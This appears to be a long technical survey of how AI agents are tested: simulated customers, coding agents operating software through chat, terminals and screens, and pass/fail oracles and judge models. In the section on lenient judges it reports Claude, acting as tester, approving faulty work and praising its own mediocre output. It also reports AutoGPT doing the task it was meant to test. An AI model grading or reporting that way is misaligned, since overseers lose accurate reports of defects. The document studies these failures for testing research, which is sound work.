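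The agent's score does not reliably reveal these errors. Jain and Sandhu had seven models play the customer in 375 tasks against the same agent. Revealing information too early was by far the most common mistake, with 480 cases, but it lowered the agent's pass rate by only about 4 points on average and often raised it. In 24.4% of passed runs, the simulated customer broke its instructions at least once. In passed runs where the customer said too much, the agent made about one fewer tool call, so part of its work went untested.

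A more expensive model doesn't necessarily follow the brief more reliably. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the whole brief in 78% of runs and cost 18 cents per run. Gemma-31B, an open model, did so in 85% of runs and cost less than 2 cents per run.

The agent's average score ranged from 64% to 80% depending on the simulator. *Lost in Simulation* found a smaller range on the full set of retail tasks, from 67% to 76%. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) found much less variation in its own tests, with standard deviations of 2.2 and 1.4 points on its two measures. The simulated user in that benchmark seems to mainly answer the agent's questions, so it may have fewer chances to change the result.

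### Errors that invent defects

The simulated user can also make a correct agent fail by forgetting half of its request, giving a wrong detail or ending the conversation too soon. Jain and Sandhu counted 134 cases in which the simulated user abandoned or changed its goal. These were far less common than the early disclosures, but they lowered the pass rate by about 52 points.

In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026), the agent chose the right tool 99.98% of the time, yet 137 of 500 workflows failed with an ordinary simulator. In half of the errors, the simulator skipped a step, did steps out of order or switched to its fallback request too early. ReUST, the paper's own simulator, cut the failures to 34.

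In *From Conversation to Query Execution* (2025), which tested agents that search hospital records, researchers had to repeat some runs because the simulated user made an error. The most common errors were leaving out a condition (41.8% of these cases), ending the conversation too early (19.5%) and doing something outside its instructions (15.6%).

Simulators sometimes do better. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), people with customer-service expertise read 194 conversations and found only four in which the simulated user made an error that could have caused a correct agent to fail. This is compatible with the 24.4% in *UserProxyBench*, which counts any breach of the brief, including harmless ones.

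For automatic repair, the share of failures caused by the simulated user matters most. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed simulated conversations and blamed the user alone for 40% of them. In failed conversations with people, users were to blame for 62%, but those failures can still help a developer. If real customers keep misunderstanding a question, the agent should probably ask it differently, but a simulator's failure to follow its instructions is no reason to redesign the agent.

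### Remedies and their measured effect

#### Uncooperative customers

The obvious way to correct for an overly helpful simulated customer is to simulate a difficult one. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) introduced simulated users that behave uncooperatively but still convey everything the agent needs. Agents succeeded substantially less often with these users. Since the agents still received the necessary information, most of this drop should reflect their weaknesses.

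Making simulated customers difficult doesn't make them realistic. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and displays of emotion became rarer. Overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on the researchers' 100-point scale, and the simulator became worse at predicting the agent's success.

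Seshadri and colleagues got similarly mixed results when they told the simulator to be less polite. The average gap shrank by 6.2 points for Indian participants and 4.9 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, but grew by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated user a typical name and a home city reduced the gap by 7.9 points for India but increased it by 8.6 for Kenya, so a prompt that helps with one group of customers can't be assumed to help with another.

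#### Consistency checks

A simulator can check its own message against the brief before sending it. Zheng and colleagues compared this with their stack of tasks, scoring each simulator from 0 to 100 on consistency, following instructions, pursuing its goals and keeping to the format. On retail tasks with their largest model, the ordinary simulator scored 73.1. Adding a verification step raised the score to 76.8, while having the simulator reflect on its message lowered it to 70.5. The stack scored 91.3. In *From Conversation to Query Execution*, correcting one error could introduce another, which may explain why reflection lowered the score.

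The stack helped the smallest model less, and that model often mishandled it. The scoring of the largest model also has a weakness, because that model played the customer, the agent and the judge. The researchers report that human experts largely agreed with the scores it gave.

With the stack, the agent's success rate rose from 50.4% to 64.4% on retail tasks but fell from 47.2% to 42.4% on airline tasks. A more faithful simulated customer can raise the rate by removing false failures, or lower it by no longer giving the agent unearned help.

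A tester can also check after the run whether the simulated customer followed its instructions and, if it didn't, mark the run inconclusive and repeat it. This works best where ordinary code can do the checking. In 54 of 658 telecom runs, Jain and Sandhu's simulated users failed to make a required change to the phone. A model checking the same runs found nothing wrong in 23 of the 54. A line of code that looks for the missing tool call would find all 54.

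#### Scripted turns

A scripted message contains a leaked fact or a wrong order number only if its writer put it there. Google's starting prompt is a scripted first turn, and AgentEval replays earlier messages to reach a late step in a conversation.

Scripts fail when the agent takes an unexpected path. If the second scripted message is "yes, go ahead" and the agent has just asked for a ZIP code, the rest of the run makes little sense. A script can also contain the mistake it is meant to prevent. In *Lost in Simulation*, the task instructions told the customer to open by giving an email address, so those runs couldn't show whether the agent would have asked for it. Neither study measured how much scripting improves the verdicts. Scripting probably makes most sense for the opening and the one message that triggers the suspected bug, with a model writing the rest.

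#### Learning from real conversations

In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) corrected simulators' habits using a collection of about 170,000 recorded conversations, some with real users and some with people playing a role. A language model compared what the person had written with what four simulators would have written at the same point, and turned the differences into instructions, such as how to phrase a request or when to give up. Their system, CUE, learned to produce such instructions for new simulated users, and it also adds example messages from similar conversations.

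They tested it on 483 of the human conversations that Zhou and colleagues had collected, in which the agent succeeded 61% of the time. The table shows how far each simulator's success rate was from that figure, in percentage points.

| Simulated user | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT 5.4 Mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt, no persona | 21 | 9 | 21 |
| PPol (personas optimised for realism) | 45 | 22 | 34 |
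| RealUserSim (personas taken from real conversations) | 43 | 11 | 32 |
| CUE | 35 | 9 | 12 |

CUE clearly improved results on Gemini, made no difference on GPT and worsened them on Llama. In these runs, CUE was given the human conversation it was imitating. When it generated customers without that conversation, the errors were 32, 10 and 12 points, so the gain on Gemini didn't depend on access to the conversation.

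PPol's result shows the risk of choosing a simulator by how natural it sounds. On Gemini, it scored highest on one measure of human-like behaviour, yet its success rate was 34 points off. Kantharuban and Mueller recommend checking directly whether simulated users produce the same outcomes as people. A company with real conversation logs can do this by giving simulators the goals of past customers and comparing the results, if the agent hasn't changed since.

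### What unrealistic users are good for

To find bugs, a simulated user has to follow its brief and reach the risky step, but it doesn't need to sound like a person. If an agent cancels a booking without permission, that is a bug however odd the simulated customer sounded. Quan and colleagues found that simulated users with deliberate strategies expose far more bugs than plain, cooperative ones. Few real customers would try to change a stranger's reservation, but a company needs to know how its agent responds when one does.

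A simulated user is also useful for comparing an agent before and after a code change, because it can make the same request to both versions any number of times. Its wording will vary, so one run of each version isn't enough. In both τ-bench studies, people talked to only one agent, so the studies can't show whether simulated users would rank two versions of an agent in the same order as people would.

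Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. Simulating the customer once in all 375 tasks costs about $6.60 at Gemma-31B's price in *UserProxyBench*, not counting the agent's model fees.

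## How a coding agent operates the software it tests

A simulated user supplies the customer's messages, but the coding agent needs a way to send them to the software and see what happens. It can use a message channel, a terminal, the structure of a web page, or the screen with a mouse and keyboard. The choice affects which faults the agent can notice.

### Four ways in

The simplest way to operate a chat assistant is through a message channel. The tester sends text and reads the replies, as AgentEval does. For command-line programs, the tester can use a terminal. It types a command, then reads the printed text and the exit code, a number that shows whether the command succeeded.

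In a browser, the tester can read the page structure, the tree of links, buttons and fields from which the browser draws the page. Traditional test scripts often find a link by its position in this tree, so they break when a designer moves it. *On the Soundness and Consistency of LLM Agents for Executing Test Cases* (Salva and Taguelmimt, 2025) includes a script that reaches one link through nine levels of the tree. A language model can instead look for that link by its name, "European University". However, a long page may not fit into the model's context, and extracting the page's text can lose the layout of a table.

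The last route uses screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard, and works with almost any program that appears on a screen. *SpecOps* (Ahmed, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses it because the agents it was meant to test included websites, a browser extension and a command-line program.

| Way in | What the tester observes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Message channel | Replies, their order, threads and reactions | Tool calls, changed data, how a message looks on screen |
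| Terminal | Printed text, exit codes, files | Anything that appears only in a window |
| Page structure | Names, types and states of page elements | Whether a person could see or understand them |
| Screenshots | What a person would see | Stored data, and anything that appears only between two screenshots |

It makes sense for a coding agent to use the software as a customer would and then check the result another way, because the tested agent's reply may not match the stored data. When Ahmed and colleagues had a language model write 99 test scripts, the scripts left out 90 necessary checks, mostly because they relied on the tested agent's account of what it had done.

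### OpenClaw's QA Lab

OpenClaw is a useful example because its developers can send the same kind of message through an invented messaging service, an imitation of a real one, or the real one itself. Its central program, the Gateway, connects the agent to messaging services through plugins.

By default, tests use OpenClaw's synthetic message channel. OpenClaw's *QA channel* explains that the channel uses the same plugin boundary as real services but keeps its state repeatable and open to inspection. A scenario can wait for a reply or check that none comes, for example when people in a group talk to each other without mentioning the assistant.

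The next layer is Crabline, a tool described in OpenClaw's *Extending the QA stack*. It starts local servers that imitate the interfaces of real messaging services, and OpenClaw's ordinary plugins connect to them. Tests with Crabline can therefore catch a mistake in how one of these plugins formats a reply, which tests on the synthetic channel would miss because that channel has its own plugin.

OpenClaw's developers test it over real messaging services with two accounts. A driver account sends messages as the customer, and OpenClaw replies from the tested account. On Telegram, according to OpenClaw's *QA-specific runners*, the driver is a user session, the tested account is a bot, and both belong to a group on Telegram's Test Server. In June 2026, these tests still used a private group on Telegram's regular service.

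Matrix, an open messaging system, allows more kinds of tests than WhatsApp because the developers can run a whole Matrix server and delete it afterwards. A test can interrupt that server, which the developers can't do with WhatsApp's, or restart OpenClaw, and then check that the assistant recovers without answering an old message twice.

| Layer | Faults it can reveal | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|
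| Synthetic channel | Replies in the wrong thread, lost memory, answers to messages meant for others | Mistakes in the plugin for a particular service |
| Local imitation of a service | Wrongly formed requests, mishandled responses | Behaviour that the imitation doesn't copy |
| Real service | Login and delivery problems, undocumented behaviour | Faults in situations that the driver account can't create |

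The developers also choose between a scripted model and a live one. The scripted model is a mock like those Kohl and colleagues use, so only the live model can reveal that the agent picks the wrong tool or ignores an instruction. Another option, still experimental, can replay recorded responses and introduce faults.

OpenClaw's release checks over messaging services use the scripted model and turn off memory search, leaving memory to other tests. This makes the checks faster and more consistent, but every layer of testing could miss a fault that occurs only when a live model, a stored memory and a real messaging service are used together.

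A test on a real service can still miss failures if it stops watching too early. According to OpenClaw's documentation at the time, the scheduled Matrix run in June 2026 used a live model and waited three seconds for an unwanted reply, so an assistant that took four seconds to interrupt a conversation could have passed. The tests also covered a shared checklist of 11 behaviours unevenly: nine on Matrix, eight on Slack, seven on WhatsApp, and four each on Telegram and Discord.

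Each scenario file in the repository gives the steps to run or points to a test program, and should also refer to the relevant documentation and code. The basic scenarios include direct and group chats, scheduled tasks, memory, a handoff to a second agent, and building a small game called Lobster Invaders. After editing a file, a coding agent can search for related scenarios.

OpenClaw's developers keep the scenarios there so that both people and the agent can see the test plan. Because the agent can see the scenarios, they can't serve as a holdout set.

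A list of scenarios also doesn't prove that anyone ran them. OpenClaw's *Canonical scenario coverage* distinguishes between the map, which links behaviours to scenarios, and the evidence file, which records what ran, on which channel, and the result. A reviewer should ask for the evidence file.

Some faults appear only after installation or an update, and a test that always starts from the newest source code would miss them. So the developers also install the packaged program in a clean container and send a message through it. Another test installs an older release, starts a conversation on Telegram, updates OpenClaw and checks that later messages still reach the right session.

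### Kilo's extension tests itself

*Inside Kilo Speed* describes how the coding agent made by the company Kilo tests its own extension for VS Code, a code editor. Kilo says browser apps were already easy for agents to operate, but the extension was harder because it nests web pages inside one another and doesn't behave like a normal page.

Kilo's agent can now open VS Code windows and use the extension as a person would. It can also compile the company's command-line program, run it in a terminal and check the output. The windows stay visible, so an engineer can see when the agent goes wrong. The company says the newest models do this "close to reliably" but gives no success rate.

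The company found the agent most useful for improving performance. The agent measures how long a feature takes, changes the code and measures again until the time falls below a target such as 50 milliseconds. One engineer spent almost all of two weeks giving it performance problems. The method works because time is easy to measure, but an agent that optimises one measurement may slow down something it doesn't measure.

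Kilo prefers this to a fixed test suite because the agent can decide what to check for each change. But an agent that overlooked a case while writing the code may overlook it again while testing. The company suggests that the human reviewer choose the edge cases and leave the clicking to the agent, which seems sensible. It also claims that agents produce much better work when they can see their own output. That may be right, but the post doesn't compare results with and without it.

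### SpecOps: separate agents for separate jobs

Ahmed and colleagues measured how well an agent can test other agents through their ordinary interfaces. Their system, SpecOps, uses six specialised agents to run each test in four phases. In one example, it tests whether ProxyAI, a commercial assistant, can reply to an email.

1. **Writing the test.** The Test Architect plans an email from David that asks for third-quarter projections, along with a request that ProxyAI answer it. The Test Analyst reviews the plan and notices that no projections exist, so it adds some.
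2. **Preparing the environment.** The Infrastructure Manager sends David's email to a real Gmail test account.
3. **Running the test.** The Engineer opens ProxyAI, types the request and checks that the text actually appeared on the screen. SpecOps takes a screenshot whenever the screen changes.
4. **Checking the result.** The Investigator looks in the account's sent folder and finds the reply. The Judge reads all the evidence and sees that ProxyAI signed the email "[your name]".

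The division gives each agent less opportunity to confuse its job with that of the software under test. AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent that the researchers used for comparison, made this mistake when testing whether Open Interpreter, a command-line assistant, could back up a folder. When Open Interpreter returned an error, AutoGPT tried to make the backup itself. A tester that takes over the task destroys the evidence of the bug it should have reported.

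SpecOps ran one test for each of 99 features across five agents. Human annotators then checked its reports and looked for bugs it had missed.

| | Scripts written by a model | AutoGPT | SpecOps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that delivered the request | 49.5% | 11.1% | 100% |
| Real bugs reported | 13 | 0 | 164 |
| False alarms | 58 | 0 | 15 |
| Visible bugs missed | 31 | 11 | 26 |

Of the 179 bugs SpecOps reported, 164 were real, a precision of 92%. Precision was lowest on a chatbot for personnel questions, where 6 of 29 reports were wrong. The annotators counted a missed bug only if it occurred during a run, so SpecOps's 86% detection rate excludes any bug that its tests never triggered. The comparison with AutoGPT is a little unfair to AutoGPT, which couldn't process images and had to work from written descriptions of sample screenshots.

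A SpecOps test cost about 73 cents and took less than eight minutes on average. The cost ranged from 20 cents on the personnel chatbot to $1.58 on an agent that operates a desktop. All 99 tests cost about $72, or roughly 44 cents per real bug, not counting the time people need to read the reports. SpecOps ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, so its accuracy and cost figures are dated.

### Tests written in plain language

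A tester can give an agent instructions such as "click on ALL NEWS" and "assert that the page has links with the term ARTEMIS" instead of writing code. Salva and Taguelmimt studied two problems with such tests. A test is unsound if it can fail a program that works correctly. Its execution is inconsistent if repeated runs on the same program give different verdicts.

Ambiguous wording can cause both problems. When told to check that the word "Course" is present four times, some models required exactly four occurrences and others accepted four or more. The same model sometimes changed its interpretation between runs.

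Salva and Taguelmimt added checks before and after each step. Before a click, their system checks that the page contains the right element. Afterwards, it checks that the agent completed the click and that the page changed. If either check fails, the verdict is inconclusive, because the testing agent may be at fault. Only a failed assertion at the end counts as a failure of the website. Ordinary code handles simple checks, and a model takes over when the code can't confirm them.

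Eight models small enough for a local server each ran 45 test cases 20 times. Of those test cases, 29 contained only an assertion. Only Llama 3.1 70B exceeded the study's minimum of 93.32% accuracy on all three kinds of step: checking that the page was ready, navigating and judging assertions. It got at least 98% of each kind right. Four models fell below 80% on at least one kind.

Those rates are per step, so errors accumulate over a test. If errors are independent, a model that gets 98% of steps right completes ten steps correctly 82% of the time. A model at the 93.32% minimum does so only half the time. Some of those errors would lead to an inconclusive verdict instead of a false failure, but the minimum still looks too low for tests that trigger automatic repairs.

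The researchers also estimated how consistent a model would be at each kind of step, using

s = 1 − 2√(p(1 − p))

where p is the share of steps it gets right. A model that is always right scores 1, and one that is right half the time scores 0. But a model that is always wrong also scores 1, because it is perfectly predictable. Qwen 3 14B behaved a little like this, failing some tests in the same way nearly every time. Rerunning a test can therefore expose an erratic tester but not one that keeps making the same mistake.

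The study has two large gaps. It excluded cloud models, which may well do better, and it didn't use deliberately faulty websites, so it can't show how many real bugs these agents would find.

### Features that need several users

A single tester can't check a group call, because someone has to start it and someone else has to answer. *Breaking Single-Tester Limits* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents MAdroid, a system for testing phone app features that need several users. A Coordinator works out how many users a task needs, what each must do and who goes first. An Operator on each phone then taps and types. An Observer monitors the actions and screens from all the phones for mistakes.

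Suppose one user must invite another to watch a video. The first Operator sends the invitation and passes control to the second, which accepts the invitation. The handoff message can include information such as a joining code. In one app, an unanswered call expires after 59 seconds, so a slow tester would never reach the conversation.

MAdroid completed 34 of 41 tasks, or 82.9%, and 96.8% of its actions matched those in traces the researchers had prepared. It also helped find 11 bugs while running 37 tasks on three versions of an app. Because the Operators take turns, the method is less suited to finding faults that occur when two people act at once, such as when both accept the last place in a call.

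Agent software in group chats also needs this kind of test. An assistant may mix up two people's requests, answer someone who isn't on its list of approved users, or exchange messages endlessly with another bot. OpenClaw's Matrix tests use a third account as an observer and check whether replies stay in the right thread.

### Counting steps

A coding agent can also show that software works but is hard to use. In *Coding Agents are Good First-Time User Testers*, the blogger simedw asked Claude Code to complete a task with a new command-line tool. The agent misread options, ran commands in a convoluted order and sometimes gave up on the tool and wrote its own program. After simedw simplified the tool, the same prompt led to the same final output in about 11 steps instead of about 20.

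One blogger suggests adding a limit to the automated tests, such as requiring an agent to sign up and create a project in no more than 15 steps. For websites, the agent should work mainly from screenshots. Otherwise a developer may meet the limit by tidying the page structure, which helps the agent but leaves two confusingly similar buttons on the screen.

Step counts can mislead. An agent may need more steps because a page loaded slowly or because it hallucinated a button. A newer model may need fewer even if the interface hasn't changed. Agents' step counts also don't transfer directly to people, as the air purifier task showed. Fewer steps may even mean worse software, such as an airline assistant that saves a step by canceling a booking without asking for confirmation.

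The drop from 20 to 11 comes from one person's experience with one tool. A more reliable test would repeat the task several times with the same model and count only the runs that reached the correct result. The agent's explanation of where it got stuck is probably more useful to a developer than the number.

### The test environment

#### Fresh state

Each run needs to start from the same state. If the support agent wrongly refunds Dana's order in the first run, the second run begins with an order that already has a refund, so the agent may refuse for a different reason. An assistant with memory may also remember the previous test.

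OpenClaw's tests run up to four scenarios in parallel by default, each with its own settings, stored state and temporary files. This separation stops a test from taking control of the developer's own installed assistant. For stronger isolation, the developers can build OpenClaw and run the scenarios inside a new virtual machine (a simulated computer), then copy out the report.

A setup failure can look like a bug in the software. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately caused 20 such failures, including a lost internet connection and a full disk. Each time, SpecOps retried, then stopped and attributed the failure to the environment without reporting a bug.

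#### Fake services and live accounts

A fake service is safe and easy to reset, but it can behave differently from the real one. If it accepts a request that the real service would reject, the test passes but the customer gets an error. If it rejects a valid request, a coding agent may change code that was already correct. Occasionally running the same scenario on both would reveal some of these differences.

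Real services avoid this problem but give the tester less control. SpecOps could only send new messages to its Gmail account. It couldn't change their dates, for instance, so a test that needs an email from last month would have to be revised. In such cases, the Infrastructure Manager adjusts the request and the expected result.

A test on a live account can also cause damage that a reset can't undo, such as sending an email to a real customer. Separate test accounts and private groups reduce this risk. SpecOps ran its file tests without administrator rights. OpenClaw gives each run exclusive use of its accounts so that two tests don't read each other's messages.

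#### Cost

Based on SpecOps's averages, the 36 refund runs from the earlier example would cost about $26 and take about four and a half hours one after another. Running them in parallel would take less time but cost the same, and it would require more test accounts. If the software under test uses a scripted model, it incurs no model fees.

OpenClaw therefore runs its Matrix, Telegram and Discord tests on the main code each night rather than on every change, though developers can also start them by hand. A fault that appears only on one of these services can enter the main code during the day and go undetected until that night's tests.

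## How a run is judged a pass or a failure

After a test run, the tester uses an oracle to decide from the record of what happened whether the run passed. Some oracles are ordinary code and always return the same verdict for the same record. Others rely on the judgment of a language model or a person.

### From stored data to human judgment

Five kinds of oracle could check Dana's request for a refund on day 31. The table runs from the firmest to the softest.

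| Oracle | What it would check | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stored data | Order 4471 has no refund | Misses false statements and skipped steps |
| Rule on the event log | The agent looked up the order and made no refund call | Misses faults that nobody wrote a rule for |
| Comparison with a reference | The tool calls or the reply match those of a correct run | Rejects correct behaviour that differs from the reference |
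| Judge model | The agent clearly told Dana that the refund period had ended | Overlooks faults, invents them, or lacks the evidence |
| Person | The same, and whether the rule itself makes sense | Slow and expensive, and people disagree |

Stored data is the strongest evidence because it shows whether a refund was recorded, but many faults leave no trace in it. Quan and colleagues looked at every run in which an airline, shop or telecom agent broke a rule, and found that the final data alone would not have revealed the violation in about 60% of them. About 40% of the runs left the database unchanged, and about 20% left it in a state that a correct run could also have produced, for example after the agent acted without an explicit yes from the customer.

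A rule on the event log can catch some of these faults by checking the order of events, for example that the agent looked up the delivery date before it refunded the order. It is harder to write code that decides whether "I guess so" counts as consent, and AgenTest leaves questions about consent to a judge model. In the plain round of its tests, 492 of the 579 checks (85%) were ordinary code. AgenTest fixes all its checks before the run so that the outcome can't influence them.

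An oracle written as ordinary code can still be wrong. MANTRA's checks are written this way, and nearly all of its alarms were false. This is partly because MANTRA tells agents to act without asking for confirmation, and the human reviewers didn't count the resulting behaviour as a bug.

Comparing a run with a reference is difficult because an agent can behave correctly in many ways. Kohl and colleagues note that a text-similarity measure gives a number between -1 and 1, so somebody still has to decide what score is enough to pass. Comparing tool calls avoids differences in wording but can be too strict. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated support desk and tried a rule that required the tools in a fixed order. The rule caught all 50 runs in which he had planted a wrong tool call. But when a real model operated the desk, the rule also flagged 27 of the 47 runs that his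 other rules had passed.

People usually make the final judgment, but they don't always agree. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) had graduate students decide whether agents had completed tasks in phone apps. Two students judging the same run agreed 88.4% of the time on average, and they settled disagreements by discussion.

### Structural tests

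Kohl and colleagues test the BMW driver assistant by applying rules to its event log. The program records a trace for each turn, which is one user message and the agent's response. Each trace consists of spans, one for each significant operation, such as reading memory, calling the model or using a tool. A shared conversation number links the traces of a longer exchange. The developer writes assertions that compare the trace with the expected behaviour and stop the test with an error if the two differ.

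A test can combine scripted and real model replies. In one such test, a driver lets the assistant diagnose his car, then says he needs winter tyres and asks about next Monday. The developers script the model's replies during the diagnosis, so every run reaches the tyre request in the same state. The real model then handles that request, and the assertions check that it listed the available appointments and booked one for fitting winter tyres.

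The same test also checks that the assistant read the vehicle's status, although the scripted reply already contained that tool call. Readers of the results need to know which steps used the real model.

The researchers wrote similar tests for an agent that investigates cloud failures. One checks that the agent looks up the system's architecture before it reads the logs, because several Amazon services produce similar errors. In another, the tools return scripted results that contain a known cause, such as a changed network rule, so the developers know the correct diagnosis.

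The tests run in layers, from unit tests to end-to-end tests. Each layer starts only if the previous one passed, which avoids wasting an expensive end-to-end run on a broken tool. Kohl and colleagues found that their developers traced failures faster this way, but did not measure how much faster.

### How accurate judge models are

A judge model can evaluate things that are hard to check with code, such as whether a refusal was clear. Researchers usually measure its accuracy by comparing its verdicts with people's. Wang and colleagues did this for 931 runs by four phone agents, using six judging methods with five models each. Accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%.

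Elaborate methods didn't reliably beat a simple prompt with a sample of screenshots, which came first with three of the five models and close to first with the other two. More evidence didn't always help. At about the same cost, GPT-5-mini was right 91.2% of the time with 16 fairly sharp screenshots and 86.6% with 192 blurry ones.

Two judges can have similar accuracy but make opposite mistakes. Wang and colleagues examined the runs that at least four of five existing methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, there were 48 such runs. It had rejected 30 that were successful, often because it relied on the last screenshot and missed that the agent had finished earlier. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, there were 78, and it had accepted 71 that were failures. In many of these, the agent had done only part of the task or ignored a condition, such as a request for the nearest car park.

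In an automatic software repair pipeline, a judge that fails successful runs would send the coding agent after faults that don't exist, and one that passes failed runs would let real faults through. A team can't assume it knows which way its own judge errs. In *iOSWorld* (2026), which compared several judges with people on 128 runs, one model's errors went in the opposite direction from all the others'.

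Some studies report closer agreement. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a judge and human annotators agreed on 95.7% of individual criteria across 100 runs. Narrow questions are probably easier to answer consistently than "did the agent succeed?". However, only one person annotated each run, so the study didn't measure how often two people would have agreed.

Agreement between the judge and human annotators also does little to reveal errors caused by evidence that neither had. For *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), the annotators received exactly what the judge received, including a list of changes to the stored data. This tests the judge's reasoning fairly, but if the list omitted a change, the annotators and the judge would probably both have missed it.

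#### Planted faults

Mohammadi had a scripted agent handle 100 support cases correctly, then planted one fault in each of 300 copies of such runs. He therefore knew which of the 400 runs were faulty, and where the faults were, without using human labels.

The first judge ran on Qwen 2.5 14B, a small model, and was given only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. It flagged 61% of the faulty runs and 33% of the correct ones. The 61% overstates how well it detected faults, because in 200 of the faulty runs the fault hadn't changed the reply. The judge got the same text for those runs as for the correct version, and flagged both equally often. It flagged between 34% and 76% of those runs, depending on the fault, and the catch rate alone would count those flags as detections.

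When the same model received every step and instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs. It flagged 69% of the faults when it still received every step but had instructions to judge only the reply.

The step-by-step judge was much worse at detecting promises the agent had invented. It caught 9 of 50, and eight of those nine contained the same sentence about a voucher. In one run it passed, the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the record. A separate check of the final reply against the log might catch such claims, though Mohammadi didn't test one.

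His other judge, the even smaller Llama 3.1 8B, caught 99% of the faults but was useless because it flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every correct one.

Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. When a real model ran the support desk, the step-by-step judge caught only 6 of the 13 runs that the rules marked as faulty. Most of the runs it missed ended early with a reply that sounded like a solution. Larger, newer models may well do better, but whatever model a team uses, it can test its judge the same way, by giving it both correct and faulty runs and counting how many of each it flags.

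#### Lenient judges

*Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026), an engineering post from Anthropic, describes building a system in which Claude writes whole applications. Early on, when Claude acted as the tester, it tested superficially, and when it did find real faults, it talked itself into deciding that they didn't matter and approved the work. Claude also tended to praise its own work, even when a person could see it was mediocre.

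Rajasekaran had a separate agent judge the application by using it in a browser. Before each stage of the work, this agent and the coding agent agreed on what "done" would mean. For one level editor, they set 27 criteria. A stage failed if any part of its grade fell below a fixed threshold.

The separate judge was also lenient at first. Rajasekaran read its logs, found verdicts he disagreed with and rewrote its instructions. He repeated this several times before he considered its grading reasonable. The judge then reported, for example, that a recording button in a music program switched on and off without recording anything, but it still missed bugs in deeply nested features. The post shows that a judge can improve, but the standard was one engineer's opinion and the post gives no error rates, so we don't know how accurate this judge became.

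#### Requiring evidence

AgenTest has the best-measured oracle here, partly because code makes most of the decisions. For the rest, it uses a judge model, Claude Opus 5.5, which must quote the record to support its verdict. Code then checks that the quotation appears in the record, and if it doesn't, the question stays undecided. The combined oracle agreed with human reviewers on 1,476 of 1,512 runs (97.6%).

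### Why most reports can be false

About one in six of the violations that AgenTest reported was false. An oracle can judge nearly every run correctly and still give many false reports, because most runs contain no fault.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs contain a defect. A judge catches 90% of the defects and wrongly flags 10% of the good runs. It reports 45 real defects and 95 false ones, so only 32% of its reports are real. In general, the share of real reports is

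dc / (dc + (1 − d)f)

where d is the share of runs with a defect, c the share of defects that the judge catches, and f the share of good runs that it wrongly flags.

| Judge | Real reports | False reports | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 10% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 10% | 50 | 95 | 34% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 2% | 45 | 19 | 70% |

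Cutting false alarms improves the result far more than catching every defect, which barely changes it. Mohammadi did the same calculation for his judges, assuming that 5% of runs have faults. Only 9% of the reply-only judge's reports would be real. All of the step-by-step judge's reports would be real, but it was tested on only 100 correct runs, so its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, 55% of its reports would be real.

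The judge in the example classifies 90% of all runs correctly, roughly the same as the best judges in Wang and colleagues' study. Nearly half of the runs in that study were failures, so false alarms mattered less than they would for an agent that mostly works. If 5% of runs had defects, a program that passed every run would be 95% accurate.

If a coding agent acted on all 140 reports, about two thirds of its repairs would be unnecessary. A second check helps if its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. If it had the same error rates as the first, it would leave about 41 real reports and 10 false ones, and 81% of the remaining reports would be real.

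Asking the same model to judge a run again is unlikely to catch a failure it missed the first time. Mohammadi took a majority vote of three verdicts from one model, which tripled the cost with no measurable gain. The vote missed 42 of the 50 invented promises, and in 32 of those cases none of the three verdicts had flagged the run. A second check should therefore use a different method, such as querying the stored data or having a person read the log.

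### Mantis: the same scenario on old and new code

Mantis, OpenClaw's tool for bugs on real messaging services, runs before/after checks on Discord.

According to OpenClaw's *Mantis* documentation, the tool builds the old and new versions in separate folders and runs the same scenario on each. It confirms a fix only if the old version fails and the new one passes. One scenario checks the reactions that OpenClaw adds to a message to show its progress. The old version shows only that the message is queued, while the new one should also show that the assistant is thinking and then that it has finished. In another scenario, the assistant replies in a thread, and the old version leaves out the attached file.

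Mantis posts the evidence as a comment on the pull request, with screenshots, short animations and links to longer videos. It downgrades a claimed pass if the result includes a version that didn't behave as the scenario specified.

A run counts as inconclusive if observations are missing or the infrastructure fails. This matters most for the old version, because the tester wants it to fail. Suppose Discord is unreachable while the old code runs and available again when the new code runs. The old code would fail and the new code would pass, so a simple comparison would confirm a fix that might do nothing. Mantis therefore has to observe the particular failure that the scenario describes.

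OpenClaw also warns that a video, an exit code or a declared expectation isn't enough to prove that the software behaves correctly. The evidence file presents results, but it doesn't establish who had the authority to run the test, whether the run used the latest version of the pull request, or whether the file's claims are true. An exit code of zero may mean only that a program finished without an error. A reply from the assistant shows that it can reply, but not that the reply is formatted correctly or in the right thread.

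Some of Mantis's Slack screenshots are drawn from Slack API data, so they can't show what Slack displayed to a user. OpenClaw tells reviewers to look at the underlying observations and how the run produced them. Where the messaging service provides data such as a reaction or a message number, OpenClaw prefers to read it directly and uses judgments about images only as a supplement.

So far, Mantis's before/after command works only on Discord, with two built-in scenarios. A separate test of OpenClaw's web chat runs only the new version, so it can show that the chat works but not that a change fixed it. A passing Mantis result isn't permission to merge.

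### When a before/after check passes by chance

An agent's results vary from run to run, so a before/after check can make a change that did nothing look like a fix. If the agent passes a scenario 70% of the time and a coding agent makes an edit that has no effect, there is a 21% chance (0.3 × 0.7) that the old version fails and the new one passes.

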